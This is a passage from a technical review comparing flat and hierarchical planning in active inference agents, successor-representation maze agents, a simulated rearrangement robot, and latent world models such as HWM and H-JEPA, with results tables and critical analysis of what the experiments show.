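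A change to the two-room example shows what can go wrong. Suppose only one of the two doors is open, with equal probability for each. The start and goal are each 5 steps from either door, and the doors are 10 steps apart. An agent that guesses correctly takes 10 steps. One that guesses wrongly walks 5 steps to the locked door, 10 to the other door and 5 to the goal, 20 in total, so the average is 15. A sign at the start shows which door is open, and reading it takes one step, so an agent that reads it always needs 11.

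If the upper level records only which room the agent is in, the upper-level state is the same before and after the agent reads the sign. Reading appears to use up a step and achieve nothing, so a planner at that level won't choose it. Using expected free energy doesn't solve this if the upper level calculates information gain only about the room, which the agent already knows. The upper-level state would have to include what the agent knows about the doors, which splits the first room's single macro-state into three: doors unknown, north door open, or south door open.

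The usual definition of value loss also uses the wrong comparison here, because it compares the hierarchy with a planner that can see the full state. That planner would know which door was open and need only 10 steps, so the hierarchy's loss would be 5 steps. An agent that has to read the sign needs one of those 5 extra steps anyway, so the abstraction accounts for only 4.

Kandemir and Çelikok found further problems with information-seeking when an active inference agent acts through an abstraction. As the number of visits n to a state grows, the expected information gain about its transitions falls in proportion to 1/n, but the error in the agent's value estimate falls only in proportion to 1/√n. After 10,000 visits, 1/n is 0.0001 and 1/√n is 0.01. An agent that always picks the action with the highest score can therefore permanently stop trying the best action while it still underestimates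 that action's value. Using the square root of the information gain, suitably scaled, fixes this. The result concerns long-run losses, so it is compatible with Nuijten and de Vries's finding that information terms helped in the first ten episodes.

The problem is worse when the agent also learns which states to merge. If it scores groupings by how well they predict their own macro-states, a coarse grouping that merges states with different best actions can score higher than the correct one. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that the agent may then never collect data that would expose the mistake, and that its total loss grows in proportion to the number of episodes. In the two-room example, a model that distinguishes only "first room" and "second room" can predict every crossing perfectly and still leave out the fact that one door is 12 steps quicker. In Kandemir and Çelikok's setting, scoring groupings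 by how well they predict future reward avoids this problem, and the loss grows only with about the square root of the number of episodes.

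## Simulated agents with hierarchical models

A limit on value loss applies to macro-states and macro-actions that are already given. An agent in an unfamiliar building has to find them itself, and several groups have built active inference agents that do this in simulation.

An early approach was to plan over places the agent had already visited. In *Home Run* (2022), de Tinguy, Mazzaglia and colleagues extended a two-level navigation model that an earlier study had run on a real robot. The lower level predicts what the agent will see after each step or turn. The upper level is a map, a graph that links visited places by the moves the agent made between them. The agent chooses a route on the map, then works out the steps to the first place on that route.

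A map like this includes a shortcut only if the agent has already walked it. Mice, however, often run home by a new, shorter path after exploring a labyrinth. De Tinguy and colleagues therefore let the agent look for shortcuts by simulating every sequence of steps and turns up to a set length. If the expected free energy of reaching home was low enough, the agent took the shortcut. Otherwise it retraced its route.

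The agent had to return home in grids of four rooms, where a door on the direct route was either open or closed. When home was six steps away and the door was open, the agent took six steps instead of the 31 it needed to retrace its route. When home was nine steps away, it averaged 23.7 steps instead of 36. It couldn't see the dividing wall from there and predicted an open door only about 27% of the time.

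The search for shortcuts does not use the hierarchy. With three possible actions at each step, there are 243 sequences of five steps and 19,683 of nine, and the predicted images become less reliable with each step. The hierarchy therefore shortened planning only along known routes. *Spatial and Temporal Hierarchy for Autonomous Navigation using Active Inference* (2023) describes a later model with three levels, for the map, individual places and the agent's own movements.

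### Finding rooms from a random walk

Rangarajan and Rao have their agent discover macro-states by wandering. It moves at random and learns a successor representation, a table M of how often a random walker starting in one state can expect to visit each other state. Later visits count for less, by a factor of γ per step. If T holds the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state in one random step, then

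M = I + γT + γ²T² + … = (I − γT)⁻¹,

where I, the identity matrix, counts the visit that the walker is making now.

A walker moves among three cells in a row, stepping left or right at random and staying put when it hits a wall. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the expected discounted number of visits to the right-hand cell is 2.54 starting from the left-hand cell, 3.10 from the middle and 4.36 from the right. If the right-hand cell gives a reward of 100 per visit, the three cells have values of 254, 310 and 436, so an agent that always moves to the more valuable neighbour will reach it. If the reward moves to the left-hand cell, the agent uses a different column of M, the matrix of expected discounted visits, and needs no new learning.

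For active inference, the agent multiplies M by the negative of each state's one-step expected free energy instead of by rewards, so a higher total is better. This avoids scoring every sequence of actions, but it gives each state a fixed score regardless of what the agent has learned on the way there. Such an agent can avoid a room where observations are unreliable, but if its states record only its location, it assigns no value to reading the sign in the earlier two-door example.

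To find macro-states, the agent treats two states as similar if a random walker starting in one often visits the other. The walker spends a long time in a room before it finds the door, so cells in the same room count as similar. Spectral clustering then divides the grid into groups, using the eigenvectors of a matrix built from these similarities. Rangarajan and Rao tried two other clustering methods, but spectral clustering found accurate groups after less training.

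The agent builds its macro-actions from the same exploration. When it crosses from one macro-state into another, the first cell it enters becomes a bottleneck state. The agent uses M to find a path to this cell from every cell in the macro-state it left, and stores the best move from each. These moves form a policy for leaving the macro-state by that exit, much like an option.

The upper level has its own small successor matrix, covering only the macro-states. Each macro-state's score is the sum of its cells' scores, and the agent chooses the macro-action that leads to the neighbour with the highest value. Once the agent reaches the macro-state containing the goal, it goes back to choosing single moves.

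Adding up the penalties for all the cells in a room is a crude summary, because it penalizes a large room with noisy observations for every cell, even if the route would cross only three. The upper level can therefore reject a room that a detailed plan would use.

### From grids to continuous mazes

The main test is a nine-by-nine grid whose walls form a winding corridor. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 100, and every other step carries a penalty of 0.1. An agent that moved entirely at random reached the goal within 1,000 steps in only 12% of trials. Rangarajan and Rao set the number of macro-states to four, and the hierarchical agent needed three macro-actions to reach the macro-state containing the goal.

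The hierarchical agent reached the goal consistently after about 750 training episodes. A flat agent, which used only the detailed successor matrix, needed about ten times as many. In a separate test after 1,200 episodes, the flat agent failed whenever it started 25 or more steps from the goal. Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action in each state by trial and error, did better than the flat agent but much worse than the hierarchical one.

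The researchers also moved the goal from room to room in a four-room grid. Both successor-based agents, flat and hierarchical, went to each new goal without retraining, while Q-learning had to relearn its values. Since the flat agent could do this too, the flexibility comes from the successor representation and not from the hierarchy.

In a second task, the agent had to pick up a key before it could get a reward at the goal. Each location counted as two states, one with the key and one without. The agent grouped these states into five macro-states and learned a macro-action that included picking up the key. A macro-state can therefore represent progress in a task as well as a place, though the agent needed more training to learn this.

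In the grid with one noisy room, the agent knows in advance how noisy each room is. It takes the longer route only when the noise exceeds a threshold that depends on the step cost, the noise elsewhere and the discount factor. Noise can also degrade the hierarchy. In the winding corridor, the agent still found good macro-states when 20% of its observations showed a neighbouring cell. At 80%, the macro-states broke into scattered pieces, and the agent got stuck at walls or circled at the boundaries.

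Mountain Car is a standard control problem in which a car too weak to drive straight up a hill has to rock back and forth to build up speed. Rangarajan and Rao divided position and speed into 100 states and grouped them into six macro-states. The hierarchical agent needed 8 decisions and the flat agent 105, but some of this reduction does not require a learned hierarchy. During exploration, the hierarchical agent held each randomly chosen action for five steps and built its macro-actions from these blocks. Holding each choice for five steps would by itself cut 105 decisions to 21.

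The largest tests were three PointMaze environments, in which the agent applies continuous forces to push a ball through a maze. The researchers divided each maze into small squares and the forces into eight directions.

| Maze | Open squares | Macro-states | Training episodes | Decisions, hierarchical | Decisions, flat | Goals reached, hierarchical | Goals reached, flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
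| U-shaped | about 220 | 4 | 1,500 | 4 | 135 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Medium | about 416 | 8 | 5,000 | 5 | 839 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Large | about 736 | 12 | 25,000 | 6 | failed after 20,000 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

The decision counts are for a single goal in each maze. The last two columns come from tests in which the agent learned the maze once and then went to several goals in turn.

### Faster learning and shallower search

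Each decision counted is either one macro-action or one small move, so the counts don't measure computation or distance travelled. In the U-shaped maze, the hierarchical agent makes 4 decisions but takes about 150 small steps. In the medium maze, the flat agent makes 168 times as many decisions as the hierarchical one. Routes there are about 100 squares long, so a flat agent that never took a wrong turn would need roughly 100 decisions, or 20 times as many as the hierarchical agent. The remaining factor of about eight comes from the flat agent's wandering.

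Rangarajan and Rao attribute the wandering to values that fade with distance from the goal. With γ = 0.95, a reward 12 squares away keeps 54% of its value, but one 100 squares away keeps 0.6% and one 150 squares away 0.05%. Neighbouring squares far from the goal therefore have almost the same value. Values actually fade faster than this, because M describes a random walker, which rarely takes the direct route. For a walker that steps left or right at random along a corridor, the value falls by about 28% per square instead of 5%.

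Small differences would be enough if the matrix were exact. When moves are deterministic, the expected number of visits to the goal from any other square is γ times the average of that number over the squares its moves lead to. At least one of those squares must therefore have a higher value, so an agent that always moves to the best neighbour can't get stuck. The flat agent fails because the errors in its learned matrix are larger than the differences it has to detect. In *Successor Representation Active Inference*, Millidge and Buckley (2022) computed the matrix directly from known transitions, but found that the calculation often became numerically unstable in larger grids.

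The hierarchy helps because its coarse matrix is much easier to learn. In the winding corridor, the detailed matrix has 81 × 81 = 6,561 entries and the coarse one has 4 × 4 = 16. Rangarajan and Rao measured each matrix's error during training and found that the coarse matrix became accurate much sooner. They attribute the hierarchical agent's better performance to this. Macro-actions also keep distances short, since the agent only has to compare values on the way to the next bottleneck.

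Shallower search explains little of the gain, because neither agent searches a tree. Each compares the values of the states it can reach next, so both have a planning depth of one. Millidge and Buckley had already shown that successor matrices let a flat agent replace a computation exponential in the horizon with one cubic in the number of states. The experiments therefore provide almost no evidence about the saving from b^d to B^(d/k).

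They don't show a saving in the cubic computation either. Splitting the large maze into 12 equal rooms and solving each separately would in principle reduce it by a factor of 144. But the hierarchical agent finds the rooms by clustering the detailed matrix for the whole maze, so it first has to learn that matrix, at least roughly.

A clearer test would give both agents exact transition tables, which removes the difference in learning, and then compare how much computation they use. Nachum, Tang and colleagues ran a similar control for agents that don't plan with a model in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (2019). A hierarchical agent steered a simulated four-legged robot through four tasks on which flat agents made almost no progress. The researchers then trained a flat agent on the experience that the hierarchical one had collected. When it learned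 from rewards summed over several steps, the flat agent did about as well in three of the four tasks, so most of the benefit of hierarchy had come from better exploration.

Exploration is less likely to explain Rangarajan and Rao's result, since their agents learn from random moves. Other work shows that hierarchy can help without exploration or search. *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping* (2025) examines a hierarchical method that learns from a fixed dataset, and finds that its advantage comes from how it turns learned values into a policy. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) explains that this step is hard for a flat agent because, even with perfect values, the best action for a distant goal can depend on the layout of the whole environment. A nearby subgoal usually makes the rule for choosing an action simpler.

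The choice of baseline also limits what the experiments show. The only outside baseline is Q-learning, which neither learns nor reuses a model. Dynamic programming on a learned transition table would have been a stronger baseline in grids this small.

The test worlds suit the method because the grids and mazes consist of rooms or corridors joined by narrow gaps, which is the structure that clustering a random walk finds. The researchers also chose the number of macro-states for every task, matching the number of rooms where there were rooms. The results do show that an agent can recover a useful division from incomplete experience and plan with it. It is unclear how well the method would work in a warehouse with no natural bottlenecks, or with the wrong number of macro-states. Mountain Car, which has no rooms, gives some reason for caution because its clusters were less stable, and the researchers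 had to blend in a measure of how close states were in position and speed to get usable ones.

### Rearranging objects in an apartment

Pezzato, Çatal and colleagues (2025), in *Mobile Manipulation with Active Inference for Long-Horizon Rearrangement Tasks*, applied a hierarchy to a much more realistic problem. The Habitat benchmark simulates a robot with a wheeled base and a seven-joint arm in furnished apartments. It has three tasks:

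- TidyHouse: move five objects from one open surface to another.
- PrepareGroceries: move two objects from an open fridge to a counter and one from a counter to the fridge.
- SetTable: take a bowl from a closed drawer and an apple from a closed fridge, and put both on a table.

The top level of the robot's model is a small POMDP. It tracks whether the robot is at the pick-up point, the drop-off point or somewhere else, and whether the object is at one of those points or in the gripper. It uses this information to select a skill, such as Move, Pick or PickFromDrawer. Each skill is a fixed series of goals for the controller below. To pick from a drawer, for example, the robot grasps the handle, pulls it back in a straight line, picks up the object and pushes the drawer shut.

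The controller turns each goal into joint and wheel movements without searching. It continuously reduces the gap between the hand and its target while pushing the arm away from obstacles. If the arm can't close the gap alone, the remaining error also drives the wheels, so the base moves closer. When an attempt to pick or place an object fails, a level between the skills and the controller tries another direction of approach.

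With this division, the top level needs only about four decisions per object: go to it, pick it up, go to the destination and put it down. The benchmark supplies the list of objects and destinations, so the robot doesn't have to work out what to move.

Pezzato and colleagues compared their robot with the best system from *Multi-skill Mobile Manipulation for Object Rearrangement* (Gu, Chaplot and colleagues, 2022). That system learns each skill by reinforcement learning and runs the skills in an order supplied by a perfect task planner.

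| Task | Active inference | Learned skills |
|---|---|---|
| TidyHouse | 72.5% | 71% |
| PrepareGroceries | 77% | 64% |
| SetTable | 50% | 29% |
| Average | 66.5% | 54.7% |

The results are averages over 100 episodes, so chance alone could shift a success rate by four or five percentage points. The two systems are effectively tied on TidyHouse, but chance would not easily explain the other two differences. Gu and colleagues trained each skill for 100 million steps, whereas Pezzato and colleagues tuned theirs by hand over a few episodes.

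The active inference robot had a floor plan, on which a conventional algorithm called A* found its routes, and it knew the state of the drawers and the fridge. Gu and colleagues' robot lacked this information and had to find its way with depth cameras and a position sensor. The researchers also wrote the active inference robot's skills and the structure of its top level by hand. The comparison shows that a hand-built active inference hierarchy can run a long household task from start to finish, but not how much of its advantage comes from active inference, the floor plan, the hand-written skills or the ability to try again.

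Retries alone could account for a large difference. A 29% success rate over SetTable's eight stages corresponds to about 86% per stage. If failures were independent and the robot could retry each stage once, the overall rate would rise to about 85%. The active inference robot reached only 50%, so many of its failures probably recurred or left it unable to try again.

Gu and colleagues' own experiments give better evidence on what the hierarchy contributes, because they varied one part at a time. In apartments with unfamiliar layouts, a single policy trained for the entire task succeeded in 1.8% of episodes. Splitting the task into skills raised this to 31.1%, but the split version also had a perfect task planner to order the skills.

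They then kept the ordering fixed and changed only the skills. Letting the base move while the arm worked raised success to 36.2%. Training the robot to navigate to any suitable spot near the target, with a penalty for collisions, raised it to 55.0%. In one episode, the robot stopped between two drawers. With a fixed base it opened the wrong drawer, but with a movable base it repositioned itself and opened the right drawer. As in the doorway problem, the upper level treats "at the drawer" as one state, but the next skill works from only some of the positions in that state.

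Training a skill from more starting positions does not solve the problem by itself. When the researchers trained the fixed-base skills from the wider range of positions they used for the mobile ones, the success rate for picking up an object in TidyHouse fell from 95% to 45%, because the object was out of reach from many of those positions.

Later work on these tasks has focused on the skills. *ManiSkill-HAB* (2024), a newer version of the benchmark, again takes the order of subtasks from a perfect planner. *MoPA* (2026) reports an average success rate of 88.3% across seven SetTable skills, but it scores each skill separately. If failures were independent, a robot with that success rate would complete eight skills in a row about 37% of the time.

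## Flat and hierarchical planners compared on learned world models

In Rangarajan and Rao's mazes neither agent searched, and Pezzato and colleagues wrote their robot's skills by hand, so neither experiment shows how hierarchy affects a planner that has to search with a learned model. Two projects from 2026, HWM and H-JEPA, test this more directly. Both use latent world models, which are neural networks that predict the future in a compressed internal code instead of in pixels. The researchers trained these models on recordings, without rewards or hand-written skills, and then gave a flat planner and a hierarchical one the same tasks.

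### Searching in a compressed code

A latent world model has two parts. An encoder turns a camera image into a list of numbers, its latent code. A predictor takes a code and an action and estimates the code of the next image. To plan, the agent encodes the current image and an image of the goal, then looks for the actions whose final predicted code is closest to the goal's code:

a* = argmin over a₁…a_h of ‖ F(a₁…a_h; z₁) − z_g ‖.

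Here z₁ and z_g are the codes of the current and goal images, and F is the predictor applied h times in a row. The agent carries out the first few actions, takes a new image and plans again, as in receding-horizon control. Since the goal is an image, the agent can use the same model to plan for goals that were not in the training data.

The actions, such as how hard to push and in which direction, are continuous, so the planner can't list them all. Many planners use the cross-entropy method, which draws random action sequences from a bell-shaped distribution, scores each one with the model, and refits the distribution to the few that score best. The method repeats these steps for a set number of rounds, then uses the mean of the final distribution as the plan.

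Such a planner evaluates only a fixed number of the b^d possible sequences, so a longer horizon makes it less likely to find a good one. Gumbsch, Sajid and colleagues (2024) note in *Learning Hierarchical World Models with Adaptive Temporal Abstractions from Discrete Latent Dynamics* that sampling a good sequence gets exponentially harder as the horizon grows. If half of all random actions are acceptable at each step, one in 1,024 random ten-step sequences is acceptable, but only one in 32,768 fifteen-step sequences. The cross-entropy method does better than blind sampling because each round builds on the last. Still, with a fixed number of evaluations, a shorter search should help mainly by increasing the number of tasks solved.

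Earlier agents had combined hierarchy with latent world models, but they depended on rewards. *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lee and colleagues, 2022) introduced Director, in which a manager network picks a goal in the latent space every eight steps and a worker network learns to reach it. The manager learns from the task's reward and a bonus for novelty. Director steered a simulated four-legged robot through four mazes using the robot's own camera, while a comparable flat agent solved only the smallest. But Director learns a single world model that predicts one small step at a time, as *Exploring the limits of Hierarchical World Models in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. Its hierarchy consists of the manager's and worker's policies, and neither searches when the agent acts.

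THICK, by Gumbsch and colleagues, has a model at each of two levels. Part of the lower model's latent code changes only rarely, for instance when the agent picks up a key or opens a door. The upper model predicts the next such change, however many steps away it is. The planner uses tree search at the upper level to find a subgoal and the cross-entropy method to reach it. Director and THICK both learn by reconstructing images and need a reward that defines the task. HWM and H-JEPA predict latent codes without generating pixels, and receive their task as a goal image after training.

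### Two timescales in one latent space

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (April 2026) describes HWM, which has two predictors that share one encoder. The lower predictor advances by a single action or a short fixed block of actions, and the upper one jumps from one waypoint in a recording to the next.

In the maze experiments, the researchers cut 60-step stretches of recorded movement into six ten-step segments. A small network, the action encoder, compresses the ten pushes in a segment (20 numbers) into a macro-action of eight numbers. The upper predictor learns to estimate the code at the end of each segment from the starting point and the macro-actions. Nobody labels the macro-actions, but training adjusts both networks to reduce the prediction error, so a macro-action comes to contain whatever helps predict where the ten pushes lead.

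HWM first searches for a short series of macro-actions whose final predicted code matches the goal image. The code predicted after the first macro-action becomes the subgoal. A second search uses the lower predictor to find primitive actions that lead to the subgoal. The agent carries out the first few, then replans at both levels. Because the levels share a latent space, the planner can compare the lower predictor's outputs with the subgoal directly, and HWM needs no separately trained policy for reaching subgoals.

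A macro-action is a point in a learned space, so there are no natural limits on where the planner can search. HWM stores the last 4,096 macro-actions from training, starts the search from their average and spread, and clips each coordinate to the range between the 2nd and 98th percentiles. These limits help keep the search from exploiting the predictor's errors. In *Mind the Gap*, Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) added an upper level like HWM's to a smaller model, which made planning worse until they constrained the search.

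*Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the false shortcuts that an unconstrained search can find "wormholes". Its planner, ID-WM, searches over random noise instead of macro-actions, and its upper model turns that noise into a state that the agent could reach within a fixed number of steps. The planner also penalizes extreme noise values, since these can still produce unrealistic jumps. ID-WM performed 135% better than a single-level planner across a set of navigation and pushing tasks, so the benefit of hierarchy doesn't depend on HWM's particular kind of macro-action.

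### Results on pushing and navigation

Push-T is a simulated task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a given position. The researchers took pairs of images 25, 50 or 75 steps apart in recordings and had the planner get from the first to the second. In the maze task, the agent moves a ball through 20 layouts that were not among the 25 in the training data. The flat planner uses the same kind of model as HWM's lower level.

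| Task | Distance to goal | Flat | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 25 steps | 84% | 89% |
| Push-T | 50 steps | 55% | 78% |
| Push-T | 75 steps | 17% | 61% |
| Maze | 5–8 cells | 100% | 100% |
| Maze | 9–12 cells | 84% | 95% |
| Maze | 13–16 cells | 44% | 83% |

Hierarchy helps little on short tasks but a lot on long ones, as one would expect from the calculations for exhaustive search. Performance still declines as the goal gets farther away, but more slowly than with a flat planner.

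The hierarchical planner did not need a much larger computing budget. For its first plan on a 50-step Push-T task, the flat planner tries 1,200 sequences of ten predictions in each of 30 rounds, for a total of 360,000 predictions. The hierarchical planner makes 240,000 at the upper level and 90,000 at the lower, although its upper network is three times as large. When the researchers varied the budget, the hierarchical planner succeeded more often than the flat one with as little as a third of the computation on Push-T and a quarter in the mazes. These savings are far smaller than the 17-billion-fold reduction from exhaustive search described earlier.

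HWM has more parameters in total than the flat model, so the researchers also tested larger flat models. On Push-T, a flat model with 98 million parameters solved 35% of the 50-step tasks and 15% of the 75-step ones. It did worse than the smaller flat model and far worse than HWM, which has 94 million parameters. Larger flat models didn't help in the mazes either. But in this test the flat model of the original size solved 63% of the hardest mazes, compared with 44% in the main results, so the gain from hierarchy in those mazes may be closer to 20 percentage points than to 39.

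Dividing the task in time was not enough by itself. An upper level that strung together the primitive actions of each segment, instead of compressing them, solved 52% of the medium mazes and 37% of the hard ones, fewer than the flat planner in both cases. Its search had fewer steps but just as many numbers to choose, because each segment contained ten actions. The saving in b^d likewise depends on the upper level having few options for each segment.

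In the hardest mazes, the success rate also varied with segment length, rising from 50% with six-step segments to 78% with twelve-step ones, then falling to 75% with fourteen. The researchers attribute the slight decline to a trade-off between abstraction and accurate prediction.

Longer steps also reduce the build-up of errors. To predict two seconds ahead on videos of real robots, the lower model makes up to 16 predictions, each based on the last, while the upper model makes one. The lower model was more accurate up to about one second ahead, and the upper model was more accurate beyond about one and a half seconds. A hierarchy can therefore use each model over the range where it is more accurate, a benefit that the counts of action sequences do not include.

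### Moving away from the goal to reach it

HWM's most striking result comes from a real Franka robot arm with seven joints and a gripper. HWM learned its models from about 130 hours of unlabelled robot video. The arm had to pick up a cup or a box and put it down elsewhere, given only a picture of the final scene. The flat planner failed all 50 trials with each object. HWM succeeded in 70% of the trials with the cup and 60% with the box.

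Pick-and-place is hard for a flat planner because the arm must first move away from its final position to fetch the cup. If the goal image shows the arm above the target spot, going straight there reduces the distance to the goal at once but leaves the cup behind. A planner that looks only a short way ahead scores this direct path as better than the detour.

In a further test, the researchers gave both the flat planner and HWM a picture of the moment of grasping as an intermediate goal. Each then succeeded in 80% of trials with both objects. The lower model was therefore good enough for the task, but the flat planner needed a subgoal. HWM provided most of this benefit without the picture. However, a subgoal both removes the need for a detour and shortens the search, so the test can't show which mattered more.

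The 50 trials cover only ten combinations of start and goal, each run five times. Repeated trials almost always ended the same way, so the effective sample is closer to ten than 50. With the cup, HWM succeeded in at least four of five trials for seven combinations, and in at most one for the other three. A more realistic comparison is seven successes in ten against none in ten, which is still a large difference.

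Most of HWM's failures were near misses or errors in judging depth. The researchers suggest that the coarse subgoals can lose details the lower level needs for precise movements. They also name the shared latent space as a limitation, because longer tasks may need coarser descriptions at higher levels.

### A separate latent space at each level

*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, October 2026) provides such descriptions, with a separate encoder and predictor at every level. The name refers to joint-embedding predictive architectures, which are models that predict latent codes instead of pixels. Each encoder above level 1 takes a code from the level below and produces a new one. In the simulated tasks, one prediction covers 5 time steps at level 1, 10 at level 2, 20 at level 3 and 40 at level 4.

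All levels train together. Each predicts its own future codes, and its errors also adjust the encoders below it. Prediction would be trivial if an encoder gave every image the same code, so a second term in the training loss penalizes codes that are not distributed like a bell curve in every direction.

The planner works from the top down, as in HWM, but encodes the goal image separately for each level. The top level searches for macro-actions that reach its encoding of the goal, and its first predicted code becomes the subgoal for the level below. That level predicts in its own finer space, then passes its predictions through the encoder above to compare them with the subgoal. The predictions only have to match the information in the coarser code. If that code records the robot's position but not its leg posture, any posture at the right position satisfies the subgoal.

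H-JEPA uses gradient descent instead of the cross-entropy method. It starts from many random action sequences and repeatedly adjusts each one in the direction that most reduces the distance to the goal. This works only if small changes to the actions detectably change that distance.

Zhang and colleagues tested the planner in Push-T and three other simulated environments. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot walks through a maze. In FourRoom, a dot moves between rooms whose doors may be open or closed, while a second dot moves about as a distraction. In Cube, a robot arm lifts a cube. Each percentage is an average over three training runs, all tested on the same 50 tasks.

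| Environment | Flat | Two levels | Three levels | Four levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 18% | 39% | 73% | 63% |
| FourRoom | 41% | 81% | 96% | 80% |
| Cube | 32% | 47% | 60% | 55% |
| Push-T | 40% | 45% | 17% | 1% |

In AntMaze, the three-level planner used less computation than the flat one. The drop from 73% to 63% with a fourth level is within the variation between training runs, so it does not show that the extra level did harm. Cube tasks are so short that the planner skips levels 3 and 4, so planning at a third level can't explain the rise from 47% to 60%. The rise may be due to changes that joint training made to the lower levels, or to chance.

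### Separating shorter searches from coarser states

Unlike a flat planner, H-JEPA divides a long search into short ones and measures progress in a coarser space. Zhang and colleagues ran two experiments that help separate the effects of the two.

The first isolates the benefit of coarser states by keeping the search flat and changing only the space in which the planner measures distance to the goal. The planner still uses the level-1 model, so its predictions and search settings stay the same. At the end of each predicted sequence, it passes the final code and the goal's code through the upper encoders and measures the distance between the results. The upper levels don't plan or set subgoals.

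The second experiment isolates the benefit of shorter searches. The researchers, including Zhang and Terver, who had both worked on the original HWM, built a version of it with the same data, training settings and number of levels as H-JEPA, but without the upper encoders. Each level still predicts and plans further ahead than the one below, but all of them do so in the level-1 space.

Zhang and colleagues describe the three-level H-JEPA's success rate in AntMaze as nearly twice that of the three-level HWM version, which implies a rate of roughly 40% for HWM.

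| | Fine level-1 space | Coarser space |
|---|---|---|
| Flat search | 18% | 22% |
| Hierarchical search | about 40% | 73% |

Coarser states alone add about four percentage points, which is within the margin of error. Shorter searches alone add about 20. Together they add 55, more than twice the sum of the separate gains. One likely reason is that a hierarchical planner uses the coarse space for every subgoal, not just the final goal. In the fine space, a subgoal specifies the position of the ant's legs as well as its location, so the lower level has to match both.

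With two levels, by contrast, coarser states alone provided more than half of the gain. Measuring distance in the coarser space raised the flat planner to 31%, compared with 39% for the full hierarchy. The 18% baseline comes from a separately trained flat model, so some of the difference may also come from training.

In the other environments, the two benefits don't always combine. In FourRoom, the hierarchy in a single space did about as well as H-JEPA. Coarser distances raised the flat planner's success with the three-level model from 43% to 71%, but added little once the search was hierarchical. In Cube, coarser distances gave the flat planner no clear benefit and in some cases halved its success, though H-JEPA still did moderately better than HWM. In Push-T, coarser distances made little difference to the flat planner, and the two hierarchies performed similarly.

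Shorter searches are the more dependable benefit. The single-space hierarchy had a higher average success rate than the flat planner in all four environments, while coarser states made a large difference in AntMaze and a smaller one or none in the other three.

Measurements along expert routes help explain why short searches work. A planner needs the distance to its target to fall as the agent makes progress. Zhang and colleagues scored this from 0, where the distance has no consistent trend, to 1, where it falls at every step. Level-1 distances scored between 0.48 and 0.75 for the final goal and between 0.89 and 1.00 for H-JEPA's subgoals. An agent on the right route to a distant goal therefore often sees no improvement, which rarely happens on the way to a nearby subgoal.

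Coarser states also give gradient descent a more useful distance to follow. The researchers coloured a map of the maze by each place's latent-space distance from a fixed point. At level 1, almost every place outside that point's immediate neighbourhood was about equally far away, so gradient descent had little to follow. At higher levels, the distance rose gradually along the corridors. The level 1 code mostly reflects details that change constantly and have little to do with location, such as the bend of each leg, so two images of the same corridor can have very different codes.

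### What the higher levels discard

To find out what each level retains, Zhang and colleagues trained small networks to predict particular facts from that level's codes. In AntMaze, the robot's location remained easy to recover at all four levels, while its posture and joint speeds became harder to recover with each level up. In FourRoom, the controlled dot's position could still be recovered at higher levels, but the distracting dot's became harder to recover.

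The model had no instructions about which facts mattered. The encoder and predictor train together, so the encoder can reduce prediction error by dropping whatever the predictor can't foresee. Successive codes are 5 steps apart at level 1 and 40 steps apart at level 4. The distracting dot moves smoothly but jumps to a random place every 35 steps on average. If the jumps occur at random at that rate, the chance of at least one between successive codes is about 13% at level 1 and 68% at level 4. At level 4, the dot's old position is therefore little help in predicting its new one.

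This sorting happened only where the data contained features that change at very different speeds. In FourRoom, AntMaze and a task with a simulated human body, the typical frequency of the fastest-changing feature was between 3 and 13 times that of the slowest, and level 2 lost much of the fast information. In Push-T, Cube and videos of real robots, the ratio was between 1.2 and 1.6, and level 2 kept nearly everything. When a hand and the block it pushes move at about the same pace, a longer time step doesn't cause the encoder to keep one and drop the other.

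The evidence for this pattern comes from six environments. Frequency is also only a rough guide to predictability, because a fast but regular motion, such as a spinning fan, is easy to predict far ahead. Separate latent spaces can also help in ways other than discarding fast detail, since H-JEPA did better than HWM in Cube, where almost nothing was discarded.

An encoder can safely drop details that are hard to predict only if the task doesn't depend on them. In AntMaze, the goal is a location, so the upper levels can ignore the ant's legs. If the goal were a particular pose, the same encoder would discard information the planner needs. Kandemir and Çelikok's theoretical result on merging states points to the same risk.

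### Enough suitable data for every level

A model with more levels needs longer training clips, because each clip has to contain several steps of the top level. The minimum length is 16 time steps for the flat model, 31 for two levels, 61 for three and 121 for four. Each clip must also come from a single episode, and Push-T episodes last only 125 steps on average, so few starting points leave room for a long clip. Per pass through the data, the three-level model had 58% as many training clips as the flat model, and the four-level model had 14%. In AntMaze, where episodes last 400 steps, the figures were 88% and 73%.

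Zhang and colleagues consider this the likely cause of the collapse on Push-T, where success fell from 45% with two levels to 17% with three. They did not test the explanation, for example by training the two-level model on equally few clips. Their results do suggest that the upper levels were at fault, since a flat search with only level 1 of the three-level model succeeded more often, in 31% of tasks. With four levels, even a flat search with level 1 succeeded in only 1% of tasks. On Cube, the four-level model did well with only 42% as many clips as the flat one, but this doesn't test the explanation because the planner never used the top two levels.

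The kind of data matters as well as the amount. In a separate AntMaze experiment, the researchers trained two levels one after the other and varied the recordings for each. Some recordings showed the ant changing direction at random every ten steps, and others showed short, purposeful walks. When level 1 learned from random movement and level 2 from purposeful walks, the planner succeeded in 67% of tasks, compared with 40% when both levels learned from a mixture. When the two kinds of recording were swapped, it succeeded in 2%.

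This makes sense because the lower level must predict the results of any movement the search might propose, so it benefits from varied examples. The upper level needs examples of actions that make progress over longer stretches. When both levels learned only from random movement, the hierarchy solved 11% of tasks and a flat planner solved 18%.

### Real scenes and a model that ignored the arm

The four simulated environments have a fixed camera and background. Zhang and colleagues also trained H-JEPA on DROID, a large collection of videos in which people operate robot arms by remote control. In DROID, the room, lighting and objects change between episodes. With the same training method, the model failed completely because its codes represented the room but not the arm.

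The training loss allows the encoder to record only the background. Because the background stays the same within an episode, every frame in the episode then gets the same code, and prediction is perfect. The term that spreads codes out doesn't prevent this, because different rooms still have different codes. Zhang and colleagues prove that no penalty based only on the overall distribution of codes can rule this solution out. In a simulated environment with one fixed background, such an encoder would give every image the same code, which the spreading term does penalize.

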